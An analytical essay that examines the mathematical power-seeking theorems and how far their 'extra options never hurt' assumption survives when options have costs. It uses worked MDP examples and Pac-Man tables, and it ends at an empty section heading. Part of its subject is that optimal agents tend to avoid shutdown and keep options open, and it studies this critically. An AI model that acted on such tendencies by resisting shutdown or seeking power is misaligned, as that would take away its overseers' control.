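# Power-seeking theorems and the assumption that extra options never hurt: which results survive when options have costs

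## What the theorems claim and what "more options are never worse" means

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents whose goals are unknown. Each shows that, in a particular kind of choice, an agent tends, across the goals it might have, to choose the option that keeps more outcomes available. The theorems grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made prominent. According to this thesis, agents with quite different goals will pursue a few of the same means, such as staying alive and holding resources, because those means serve so many goals. The thesis matters in the debate about advanced AI because it would let people predict how a system will behave while knowing almost nothing about its goals.

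Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal defences of the instrumental convergence thesis nor the theorems establish it in the strong form that the case for existential risk needs. A narrower question comes first, which is whether the theorems still hold when extra options have drawbacks. The proofs assume at some point that a larger set of reachable outcomes is never worse than a smaller one, but outside a model, extra options come with prices, waiting, upkeep and side effects. To tell which theorems survive these drawbacks, we first need to clarify the assumption, which splits into four claims.

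### One outcome on the left, two on the right

An agent stands at a starting point. If it goes left, it passes through a hall and arrives at outcome A, where it stays for good. If it goes right, it reaches a fork, where it picks outcome B or C and then stays there for good. The hall is there only to make both routes equally long.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models choices like this as Markov decision processes (MDPs). The six places (start, hall, fork, A, B, C) are states. Going left and going right are actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy assigns one action to every state. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29.

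A policy's visit distribution records how much time, after discounting, the agent spends in each state:

f(γ) = sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at step t)

For "go left" at γ = 0.9 this gives 1 for the start, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for A. The entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10. The set F(s) of all visit distributions available from state s is the formal stand-in for the agent's options there. Optimal value is the best discounted total within reach:

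V(s) = the maximum, over all f in F(s), of f(γ) · r

where r is the reward function written as a list of numbers. Put 10 on A, 5 on B and 0 everywhere else. Going left is then worth 81 and going right at most 40.5, so an optimal agent goes left.

From optimal value Turner and colleagues build their measure of a state's power:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

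POWER measures how well an agent with a random goal can do on average from a given state, per step, excluding the reward for being in that state. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the hall has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw, and the fork has POWER 2/3, the mean of the higher of two draws.

POWER differs from optimality probability, which is the chance that an action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on earth except one. They could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that place too, but for nearly every destination they would do better to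 leave at once.

Both quantities depend on how one draws the goals. A distribution that always rewards A and nothing else gives the hall more POWER than the fork. Turner and colleagues therefore count goals within an orbit:

orbit of R = all reward functions obtained from R by permuting which states receive which rewards

An inequality such as "right is better than left" holds for most goals when, in every orbit,

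number of goals for which right is strictly better ≥ number for which left is strictly better

The full definition permutes probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single reward function is a special case. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man, where one way leads to death by a ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. Their numbers, 10, 5 and 0, fit the present choice as well:

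| A (left) | B (right) | C (right) | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Right wins four of the table's arrangements and left wins two, but the table shuffles only the three final outcomes. If the 10 and the 5 can land on any of the six states, right wins 19 of the 30 arrangements at γ = 0.9 and left wins 11. "Most" is a weak word here because a tie satisfies the definition and each goal in an orbit counts once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with it.

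One more definition links the count to the layout of the environment. A set of options X contains a copy of X′ when

φ · X′ is a subset of X, for some permutation φ that only swaps states in pairs

Swapping the hall with the fork and A with B turns "go left" into "go right, then B". The options on the right therefore contain a copy of those on the left, plus "go right, then C". On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a shopper who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. Anything the shopper can still do after the insult has a counterpart after asking for the lift. He also called the requirement delicate, because the match must be exact. If the hall is removed, so that left leads straight to A, then at γ = 0.9 the agent's weight on A becomes 9, while going right still puts 0.9 on the fork and 8.1 on B or C. No swap of states can then make the weights for going left match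 those for either option on the right.

### What the three papers prove

Turner and colleagues study optimal agents in finite MDPs. They prove that, for most distributions over goals, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its options contain a copy of the other's. The comparison can ignore options that are never the single best for any goal. They prove a matching result for actions: if the options after one action contain a copy of those after another, and the agent can reach the states involved only through this choice, then the first action is optimal at least as often for most goals, at every discount rate. Their broadest theorem concerns average-optimal agents, which maximise long-run reward per step and so give no weight to anything that happens only finitely often. When one set of final states or cycles contains a copy of a smaller set, these agents tend to end up in the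 larger one. If shutdown is one final state among several, they tend to avoid it.

That last result depends on what the model counts as a final state. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what happens if every game of Pac-Man ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then don't necessarily tend to stay alive.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable when permuting its goal parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each parameter setting that favours the small set has n permuted settings that favour the large one, with no permuted setting counted twice. Then each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour the large set as settings that favour the small one. In the table above, n is 2.

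Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finite decision trees instead of Markov models. The options are lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and the agent maximises expected utility with a utility function drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. If one branch offers every lottery that the other offers and more, the agent is strictly more likely to take it. If it offers only a permuted copy of the other's lotteries, perhaps with additions, the agent is at least as likely to take it. Tarsney defines power in several ways, which differ in how the larger set of lotteries contains the smaller, and proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict choices in this manner. An agent content with nearly every outcome wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent content with almost none wants a better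 chance at its favourites, so for some pairs of situations the two agents choose differently.

### Four claims inside one slogan

Stated without qualification, "more options are never worse" can mean any of the following.

Claim (a), option monotonicity, is that if X is a subset of X′, the maximum over X′ is at least the maximum over X. For example, the maximum of {3, 7} is 7. Adding a 2 leaves it at 7, and adding a 9 raises it to 9. No observation could refute this claim, because it is purely mathematical.

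Claim (b) is a factual claim about an environment: gaining power gives the agent a set of options that contains its old set, or a copy of it. If the new set contains the old one, every agent does at least as well as before, whatever its goal. If it contains only a copy, some agents do worse. For example, the agent with 10 on A gets 81 on the left and 40.5 on the right, although the right offers twice as many outcomes. This doesn't contradict claim (a), because {B, C} does not include A. The copy guarantees that for each agent that loses by going right, another agent, with the same rewards assigned to different outcomes, gains by going right.

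Claim (c) is that the class of goals under consideration is closed under permutation, so the mirror images of each goal are also counted. A designer who always makes the left-hand outcome at least tolerable could exclude every goal in the table that gives A nothing, which would leave two goals favouring each direction. If the goals that give A only 5 are excluded as well, every remaining goal favours left. Turner and Tadepalli include closure in their definition of a retargetable procedure, which requires each permuted parameter to be an allowed one. But closure alone doesn't produce a tendency. Turner pointed out on AXRP that if goals can assign value to entire histories of actions and observations, then at least in deterministic environments as many of them favour any one action as any other.

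Claim (d) is about how the agent decides: it is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. For an agent that maximises, the other three claims lead to it. For other agents, it can hold or fail regardless of what the options are worth. For example, an agent that picks among A, B and C with equal probability ends up on the right two times in three whatever the rewards, and one that always goes left never does. Claim (d) is implicit in the word "implying" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis, which Turner and colleagues quote. That word links the usefulness of certain means to the likelihood that agents pursue them.

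### Free disposal

Economists have a name for the assumption that usually stands behind claim (b). Oyama (2016), in *Producer Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives the textbook form. Let Y be the set of production plans open to a firm, with inputs as negative numbers and outputs as positive ones. Free disposal holds if

y in Y and y′ ≤ y together imply y′ in Y

A firm that can turn 5 units of labour into 2 of cloth can also turn 5 into 1, or use 6 to make 2, because it can always waste labour or cloth at no further cost. Similarly, an agent choosing among options can ignore anything it gains, without penalty, and still get what was available before.

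Bergstrom (2018), in *Free Disposal*, opens with a shop in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* where the assumption fails. One egg costs fivepence farthing and two cost twopence, but whoever buys two must eat both. Alice buys one. Suppose the first egg is worth 8 pence to her and having to eat a second is worth minus 7. Buying one egg then leaves her 2.75 pence better off, and buying two leaves her 1 penny worse off. If she could throw the second egg away, buying two would leave her 6 pence better off. The offer of two eggs does her no harm because she can decline it, and that is claim (a). But owning two eggs gives her the option of having only one if, and only if, she can get rid of the other. Bergstrom's strict condition for disposal is that it must use up no other inputs and produce no other outputs, including noxious ones.

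Free disposal therefore supports claim (b). Claim (a) needs no support.

Tarsney's examples of convergent goals rely on the assumption that extra options never hurt. Survival gives an agent a larger set of lotteries than destruction because, "with a modicum of idealization", a surviving agent could do nothing and get the lottery it would have had if destroyed. New information enlarges the set because the agent could ignore it and act as it would have without it. In both cases the agent keeps its old options only because ignoring the new ones costs nothing. Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's objection to such results, that "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable" simply because of what "cost-free" means. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still approximate real choices, as results about free information do, but grants that real options will rarely if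 ever be related so neatly. How good the approximation is depends on the costs in each case.

Costs don't affect claim (a). If every outcome is listed net of its cost, adding outcomes to the list still cannot lower the maximum. Costs can break claim (b) or claim (c), depending on how the modeller records them. Suppose there is a toll at the fork. If the modeller writes it into the outcomes, the right-hand side offers "B, less the toll" and "C, less the toll". Neither is a counterpart of plain A, so the right-hand side no longer contains a copy of the left. If the modeller instead leaves the map of states alone and enters the toll as a negative reward at the fork, the copy remains, because visit distributions do not depend on rewards. But every goal in the class now has the same negative reward at the fork, and swapping hall and fork produces a goal that charges the toll in the hall, which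 is outside the class. The theorem of Turner and colleagues still holds for the full orbit, but that orbit includes goals that reward paying the toll. A reader who checks only one of the two claims can therefore miss the toll's effect.

### The order of checks

To judge whether a theorem applies to a given situation, work through these steps in order.

1. Write down what each course of action leaves reachable, and note every price, delay, burden of upkeep and side effect, together with whether it belongs to the outcomes or to the rewards.
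2. Test claim (b). See whether the larger set contains the smaller as it stands, which would mean that no goal loses. If it does not, look for pairwise swaps that give an exact copy. If there are none, the theorems about maximising agents give no verdict.
3. Test claim (c). Apply the same swaps to the goals the agent might plausibly have, costs included, and see whether each result is again a goal on the list.
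4. Test claim (d). Find out whether the agent maximises, whether permuting its goals would at least redirect its choice, or whether it would choose the same way regardless.
5. Count the goals on each side with the costs in place, and note whether the result is a majority or only a tie.

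## Where the proofs about optimal policies use the assumption

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems by pairing each goal that favours the smaller set of options with a goal that favours the larger set. The partner assigns the same rewards to different states. No two goals share a partner, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proofs need the assumption that extra options never hurt to show that each partner favours the larger set.

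### The chain of inequalities

Let Small and Large be the two sets of options, and let φ be a swap of states that turns Small into a subset of Large. Call that subset the copy. Write best(Small, u) for the value of the best option in Small under goal u, and φu for the goal that results from applying the same swap to the rewards of u. If u favours Small, then

best(Small, φu) ≤ best(Large, u) < best(Small, u) ≤ best(Large, φu)

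Comparing the two ends shows that φu favours Large.

Suppose only the final outcomes count in the choice between A on the left and B or C on the right, and u gives 10 to A, 0 to B and 5 to C. Swapping A and B produces φu, which gives 0 to A, 10 to B and 5 to C. The chain is then 0 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

The middle inequality is just the supposition that u favours Small. The last one has two parts:

best(Small, u) = best(copy, φu) ≤ best(Large, φu)

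The equality holds because swapping options and rewards together only renames the states: A is worth 10 under u, and B is worth 10 under φu. The inequality holds because the copy is a subset of Large. The first inequality in the chain has the same two parts, starting from φu:

best(Small, φu) = best(copy, u) ≤ best(Large, u)

This time the equality also relies on the fact that swapping twice restores the original goal u, which is why the definition of a copy allows only pairwise swaps. If φ cycled three states, applying it twice would not restore u.

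The proof therefore uses option monotonicity twice, once at each end of the chain. In Appendix E of the paper, the chain is equations 38 to 41, and both outer inequalities come from Lemma E.21. In the proof of that lemma, equation 34 is the step where the set grows from the copy to all of Large. This step is claim (a), which holds whatever the options cost. Claim (b) is used one line earlier, at equation 33, which holds only if the swapped options are available in Large. Claim (c) keeps φu in the class of goals under consideration, and where it fails, u has no partner in that class.

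A counting argument, Lemma E.16, finishes the proof. Two different goals cannot have the same partner, because undoing the swap gives back only one goal. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many goals that favour Large as goals that favour Small. Tied goals need no partner because the definition of "most" excludes them.

### States with more options have more POWER

Under Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then state s has at least as much POWER as s′ at every discount rate, for most distributions over goals with bounded rewards. An option is non-dominated if it is the single best for some goal at some discount rate. The chain carries over from single goals to distributions because equation 34 holds for each goal and so also holds on average.

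In the running example, s is the fork and s′ is the hall. Under the goal u above, with no reward for the hall or the fork themselves, the hall has POWER 10 and the fork has POWER 5. Under φu, the hall has POWER 0 and the fork has POWER 10.

The premise is a strong condition on the environment. At γ = 0.9, the only option in the hall puts a weight of 1 on the hall and 9 on A, so some option at the fork must put 1 on the fork and 9 on B. The match must hold at every discount rate, so the two routes must visit corresponding states at the same steps with the same probabilities. Dominated options need no match, which weakens the condition slightly. If an agent can settle in either of two states or alternate between them forever, alternating is never better than settling in the better one, so it needs no counterpart on the other side.

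Turner and colleagues add a stricter version. If s has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions. They show that s has strictly more POWER when each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous, bounded distribution. Permuting the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so it is the only one in its orbit, and s has more POWER throughout that orbit. The fork's POWER of 2/3 against the hall's 1/2 is an example. Not every orbit has a strict majority, though. A goal that rewards all states equally is also alone in its orbit, and the two states tie there.

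Proposition 6.6 does not predict where agents go, since the way to a state with more POWER may be a detour.

### Keeping options open tends to be optimal

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. It has two conclusions. Both require that the options open to policies that take a at s contain a copy of those open to policies that take a′ at s, and each has a further condition of its own.

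The first conclusion is that action a leads to at least as much POWER as action a′ for most distributions, provided the agent cannot return to state s after taking a′. A policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so a policy that takes a′ at s takes it on every visit. If the agent could return to s, the POWER of the state after a′ would include the possibility of taking a the second time, and the premise does not cover that possibility.

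The second conclusion, that a is optimal at least as often as a′, requires that the agent can reach the states that follow a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions or an action with identical effects. This condition is needed because an optimal action must do at least as well as every other option available at s, including those reached through a third action.

The proof of this second part uses two forms of monotonicity from Lemma E.26. Removing rivals of a set (equation 47) or adding options to the set (equation 48) never lowers the probability that the set contains the best option. The two outer inequalities in the new chain (equations 60 to 63) each use both forms. Between them, the proof applies the swap to all the remaining rivals, and the swap must leave that set of rivals unchanged.

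Without the condition the result can reverse. Suppose going left leads through the hall to A, going right leads through the fork to B, and a third action leads straight to B. The options on the right contain an exact copy of those on the left. Now distribute the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 over the hall, the fork, A and B in all 24 ways, at γ = 0.9:

| Action | Optimal in |
|---|---|
| Left, through the hall to A | 12 of 24 |
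| Right, through the fork to B | 4 of 24 |
| Straight to B | 8 of 24 |

An agent that prefers A goes left, and an agent that prefers B goes straight to B unless it likes the fork more than B. The swap turns "straight to B" into "straight to A". No action leads straight to A, so the swap changes the set of rivals.

Turner and colleagues suggest that, by Proposition 6.9, optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it reduces the available options. "Tend" can be a weak claim, however. In the smallest model of that choice, an agent decides once whether to break the vase or leave it whole, and it can still break a whole vase later. Swapping "whole" and "broken" satisfies the proposition's premise. But a discounting agent that prefers the vase whole leaves it whole for ever, and one that prefers it broken breaks it at once, so each orbit with two different rewards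 splits evenly between the two actions. The strict version of Proposition 6.9 requires an extra option that is the single best for some goal among everything available at s, including the options behind the other action. Here the extra option is breaking the vase later, which is never the single best. A larger room might contain an option that qualifies, but whoever applies the proposition has to find it.

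### Where average-optimal agents end up

The broadest theorem does not require matching routes. Only the long run matters for average-optimal agents, so Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. Staying in A gives A a share of 1, and alternating between two states gives each a share of 1/2. The hall's share is 0. If the hall is removed, so that left leads straight to A, this theorem still applies but the discounted theorems do not.

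Theorem 6.13 takes two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Its premise is that

- the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and
- every other non-dominated recurrent distribution available from s avoids all the states that appear in either set.

For most distributions over goals, the larger set then contains an optimal choice at least as often as the smaller one. The second clause serves the same purpose as the condition about third actions in Proposition 6.9: it ensures that the swap doesn't affect the remaining options. The proof uses the same lemmas, so it relies on monotonicity at the same two equations.

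Corollary 6.14 uses the theorem to compare ending up in a single state x with ending up anywhere else. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching x and staying there, and can do the same with some other state y. The smaller set then contains only the distribution for staying in x, and the larger set contains all other recurrent distributions. Exchanging x and y turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and the clause about other distributions holds automatically because the two sets cover every recurrent distribution. So for most distributions over goals, average-optimal agents end up somewhere other than x at least as often as in x. If y is the only alternative, this may be a tie, since a goal that assigns 10 to x and 0 to y is matched by one that assigns 0 to x and 10 to y. If there is a third state the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in, it is false that, for most distributions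 over goals, agents end up in x at least as often as elsewhere.

This premise is far easier to satisfy than the others, but the corollary is not specific to shutdown. It applies equally to A, B and C, and to every spot in a room where a robot could stand still. Turner and colleagues point out that their robots tend not to idle for ever in the centre of the room, though they may well pass through it. But an agent that enters a terminal state such as shutdown stays there, so tending not to end up in it means tending not to enter it at all.

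The theorem also doesn't determine which action the agent takes now. Inferring actions from destinations requires a fact about the map, such as that two actions lead to separate sets of destinations. In Pac-Man, going left toward the ghost leads to only one final state, while other directions lead to thousands of final states and cycles, so average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

### From a majority to a ratio

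Turner and colleagues left open whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that several swaps can guarantee a stronger tendency, and illustrate this with a Pac-Man example that uses utilities of 10, 5 and 0. One swap exchanges the utilities of death and the cherry, and another exchanges those of death and the apple. Each triple in the table lists the utilities of death, cherry and apple, in that order.

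| Goal that favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The four new goals are all different and all favour staying alive, so they account for the four of six arrangements that favour survival. A single swap would have guaranteed only two such arrangements.

Similarly, if Large contains n copies of Small that do not interfere with one another, the ratio is at least n to one in every orbit. Suppose right leads only to B. One permutation swaps A and B, and another swaps A and B and also the hall and the fork. Although there are two permutations, B is still a single outcome, and the ratio for average-optimal agents is still one to one.

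Turner states the same scaling law for optimal policies in the blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller, at least n/(n + 1) of the variants of any reward function make some option in the larger set optimal. That is 2/3 for two copies and 3/4 for three. The bound is slightly weaker when the sizes don't divide evenly. If dying leads to 2 final states and living to 51, the larger set holds 25 separate copies of the smaller with one state left over, which gives 25/26, or about 96.15%. Turner conjectured that the true bound is 51/53, about 96.23%. This is easy to check for plain final states, because each of the 53 is equally likely to have the highest reward.

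These ratios depend on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. Doubling the number of outcomes on both sides leaves the ratio unchanged, but describing only one side in more detail raises that side's share. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the post, and Turner accepted the point.

In May 2023 Turner added a note that calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reasons are that reward functions are not goals and trained policies are not optimal. These objections don't affect the arithmetic, but they limit which agents the theorem describes. A thousand-to-one ratio among reward functions does not by itself give the probability that a trained system will behave in a particular way.

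### When no goal loses

All the results so far are about cases where Large contains a copy of Small. If Large contains Small itself, we get the much stronger conclusion that no goal favours Small. The swap φ can then be the identity, so φu is u, and the last inequality in the chain becomes best(Small, u) ≤ best(Large, u). This contradicts the supposition that u favours Small, so no pairing of goals is needed.

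The difference shows up in the count. Let left lead to A, and ignore the time spent on the way. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0:

| What right offers | Better to go right | Tied | Better to go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 4 goals | 0 | 2 goals |
| A, B or C | 4 goals | 2 | 0 |

Adding A to the options on the right makes going right as good as going left for the two goals where it had been worse. It doesn't add any goals for which going right is strictly better. Since going right is now at least as good for every goal, the argument no longer needs a list of permuted goals or an assumption about which goals are likely.

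Informal arguments for power-seeking, such as the argument that a surviving agent could always do nothing, usually rely on this stronger relation, true containment. In Proposition 6.9, however, true containment can occur only if the two actions have identical effects. The options there are complete records of which states the agent visits, so actions that lead to different next states produce records that differ from the first step onward. For a discounting agent, reaching A through the fork is a different option from reaching A through the hall. So for discounted choices between actions with different effects, the proposition never establishes more than a majority.

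The set of recurrent distributions available from one state can fully contain the set available from another. In the running example, the agent can end up in A, B or C from the start, but only in A from the hall. Judged by long-run reward, the start is therefore at least as good as the hall for every goal. With discounting, the start is again worse for some goals. If the reward at A is 10 and γ = 0.9, the hall is worth 90 and the start is worth 81, because A is one step further from the start.

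### How to recognise a failed premise

The premise fails when no swap maps the smaller set into the larger one. With many states, nobody can try every swap, but a few checks are enough to decide most cases.

1. Write down the weights of each option in the smaller set, from largest to smallest, without the names of the states. Use discounted weights for a discounting agent and long-run shares for an average-optimal one. A swap moves weights from state to state and never changes their size, so the larger set must contain an option with the same list.
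2. Look for a single swap that matches all the options at once. Matching each option by a different swap is not enough.
3. Apply that swap to every option that belongs to neither set. The collection of those options must come out unchanged.
4. Look for an option in the larger set, outside the copy, that is the single best for some goal. Without one, expect a tie.

Chance is a common reason for failing the first check, and Turner and colleagues name irregular randomness as an obstacle to applying Theorem 6.13. Suppose going left always leads to A, while going right lets the agent try for B or C. Either attempt succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in a pit for good. Going left gives A a long-run share of 1, while each option on the right gives B or C a share of 0.8 and the pit a share of 0.2. Swapping states can't turn one set of shares into the other, and adding more options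 like B and C doesn't change this. Corollary 6.14 doesn't help either, because A is the only state the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in.

The conclusion can still hold when the premise fails, but one has to count arrangements to find out, and the result can differ between orbits. Going left is worth the reward on A, and going right is worth 0.8 times the better of B and C plus 0.2 times the pit. If the four rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, right is better in 16 of the 24 arrangements and left in 8. If they are 10, 10, 9 and 0, left is better in 7 of the 12 arrangements and right in 5. An agent that is happy with three of the four states mainly wants to avoid the fourth, and when that bad state is the pit, only going left avoids it for certain.

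The theorem's guarantee about every orbit fails even when the options almost satisfy the assumption. If the doors' success rate is raised to 99% and the rewards are 10, 10, 9.95 and 0, left still wins by 7 to 5. For any success rate below 100%, moving the third reward close enough to 10 gives the same result. However, Turner's *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* sketches an argument that if rewards are uniformly distributed, a small change in the options should produce only a small change in the probability that an action is optimal, so most orbits should still agree with the theorem. This is plausible for the overall probability.

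## Agents that do not maximise: larger sets chosen more often without being worth more

For most goals, an optimal agent favours the larger set because the best option there is at least as good as the best option in the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli obtain the same majorities of goals for agents that choose at random, settle for anything good enough, or do as badly as they can. For these agents, the larger set may be worth no more than the smaller one, and is sometimes worth less. The proof still has a step in which a set grows, but that step relies on a fact about probabilities that holds whatever the options are worth.

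### Redirecting a choice

Write f(X | θ) for the probability that an agent with goal parameter θ ends up with an outcome in X. The parameter can be a reward function, but any setting that permutations can rearrange will do. Under Definition 3.3, a decision procedure is simply retargetable from Small to Large if one permutation φ redirects every parameter that favours Small:

if f(Small | θ) > f(Large | θ), then f(Small | φθ) < f(Large | φθ)

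One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has no rewards. The agent takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left if the number is 1 and right otherwise. Swapping 1 and 2 redirects it. An agent that always goes left fails the definition because no setting changes its choice. An agent that picks A, B or C with equal probability passes without being redirected, since it never favours left.

Definition 3.5 extends this to n permutations. For every θ in an orbit that favours Small,

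- each of the permuted parameters φ₁θ, …, φₙθ favours Large,
- each of them belongs to the class of allowed parameters, and
- two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6, the n-to-one majority, then follows by the same kind of counting as for optimal agents. If k parameters in an orbit favour Small, each permutation sends them to k parameters that favour Large, and the third condition ensures that these groups do not overlap. For the agent with the numbers, k is 1 and n is 5.

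### The step where the set grows

Applying the theorem requires showing that a procedure is retargetable. Lemma B.7 in the paper's supplement breaks this into four conditions. Let Copyᵢ be the part of Large that corresponds to Small under the swap φᵢ.

1. If θ favours Small, then f(Small | θ) ≤ f(Copyᵢ | φᵢθ). After the swap, the copy is at least as likely as Small was before it.
2. The permuted parameter φᵢθ is allowed.
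3. f(Copyᵢ | θ) ≤ f(Large | θ).
4. If θ favours Large, then applying φᵢ does not lower f for any of the other copies.

The first condition requires that the copy exist, which is claim (b), and that the agent treat it no worse than the original. The second is claim (c), that the class of goals contains the permuted ones. The fourth prevents different swaps from producing the same partner. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function for the Pac-Man choice that meets only the first three. Each setting that favours death has two partners that favour survival, but each partner is shared by two settings, so three settings favour death and three favour survival, instead of two and four.

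Condition 3 applies when the set grows from the copy to Large. The proof uses it at equations 26 and 29, the two ends of a chain like the one for optimal policies. Its meaning depends on f, which can be any numerical quantity in the lemma. If f is the best attainable value, condition 3 is option monotonicity. If f is the probability of choosing from a set, condition 3 means only that any chosen outcome in the copy is also in Large. In the same way, a die is at least as likely to show an even number as a two. Turner and Tadepalli call this property of probabilities the monotonicity probability axiom.

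Option monotonicity compares the best option in one menu with the best option in a longer menu. The probability axiom compares the chance that the choice falls in one part of a single menu with the chance that it falls in a larger part. Because the menu stays the same, the axiom doesn't depend on whether extra options help or harm.

Condition 3 is guaranteed, so the result depends on the other conditions. Theorem A.13 shows that they hold for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that Large contains n copies of Small and each swap leaves the whole menu unchanged. Such rules include maximising, minimising, picking the best of a few random draws, and quantilising (picking at random from a top fraction of the options).

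### Four choosers compared

The table again uses the example with outcome A on the left and B or C on the right, with utilities 10, 5 and 0 assigned to them in every possible order. It gives the probability of ending up on the right. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and the temperature T measures how noisy the choice is. A satisficer picks with equal probability among all outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold.

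| Utilities of A, B, C | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| **Right is more likely in** | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6, with 4 ties |

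The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's version gives two thirds for all four choosers, but the entries for the satisficer show two wins for right, none for left and four ties. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that right win at least twice as often as left.

The theorem does not require that extra options raise attainable utility, as the minimiser shows. A minimiser gets the lowest utility in whatever set it chooses from, so adding an option can never raise what it gets. Averaged over the six arrangements, it would get 5 if it had to go left and 5/3 if it had to go right. It still goes right in four of the six arrangements, and in each of those four it gets less than it would have on the left.

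Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, so judged by −u, the minimiser gains from extra options like any other maximiser. But other choosers covered by the theorem do not benefit even by their own standard. The random chooser averages 5 on either side and still ends up on the right two times in three. A noisy chooser can even lose by ending up there. Suppose A and B are worth 5, C is worth 0, and a Boltzmann chooser has a temperature of 10. It ends up on the right 62% of the time, and it averages 3.1 there because it often picks C by mistake, whereas A would have given it 5 for certain.

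These results apply to agents that choose among outcomes. An agent that instead picks left or right at random at the start goes left half the time, however many outcomes lie on the right. A Pac-Man that moves at random will probably meet a ghost early, even though it must get past that ghost to reach most final states. Applying the theorem to a random or noisy agent therefore requires showing that the agent randomises over destinations and can reach the one it picks.

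### Outcomes the agent cannot find

POWER is calculated as if the agent knew the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out in Appendix C of their paper that this gives odd results. For example, a lottery ticket buyer counts as having the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket.

Their example has 10^(10^10) actions in every state. At the start, half the actions lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one to outcome 4, and all the rest to outcome 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon finds outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but has practically no chance of finding 3 or 4.

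Turner and colleagues therefore define a suboptimal version of POWER. It replaces the best attainable value with the value of the policy that the agent would actually follow for each goal. If each outcome's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1 and the agent is fully patient, the figures are:

| What the agent knows | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach every outcome | 2/3 | 3/4 |
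| How to reach all except 3 and 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Knowing more raises the agent's POWER at the start from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6, although the environment stays the same. In the middle row, the agent does better where fewer outcomes are reachable.

Option monotonicity still holds in this example, but the agent does not attain the best of the three outcomes on the right. It also does not switch from outcome 1 to outcome 3 when we swap their rewards. Among the outcomes it can find, two are on the left and one is on the right, so the counting argument favours left by at least two to one in every orbit. The proof is sound, but anyone who applies it to such an agent has to count only the outcomes the agent knows about.

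The same thing happens with real learning algorithms. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player needs a key to leave the first room, and most of the items lie outside it. An agent that maximises a reward for the items it holds would leave the room under most choices of reward. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that the deep Q-network, an early game-playing algorithm, never picks up the key. It therefore receives zero reward during training, whatever rewards the designer has assigned to swords or torches. Permuting those rewards cannot change what it learns, so it stays in the first room under every permutation.

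### When a longer menu is worth less

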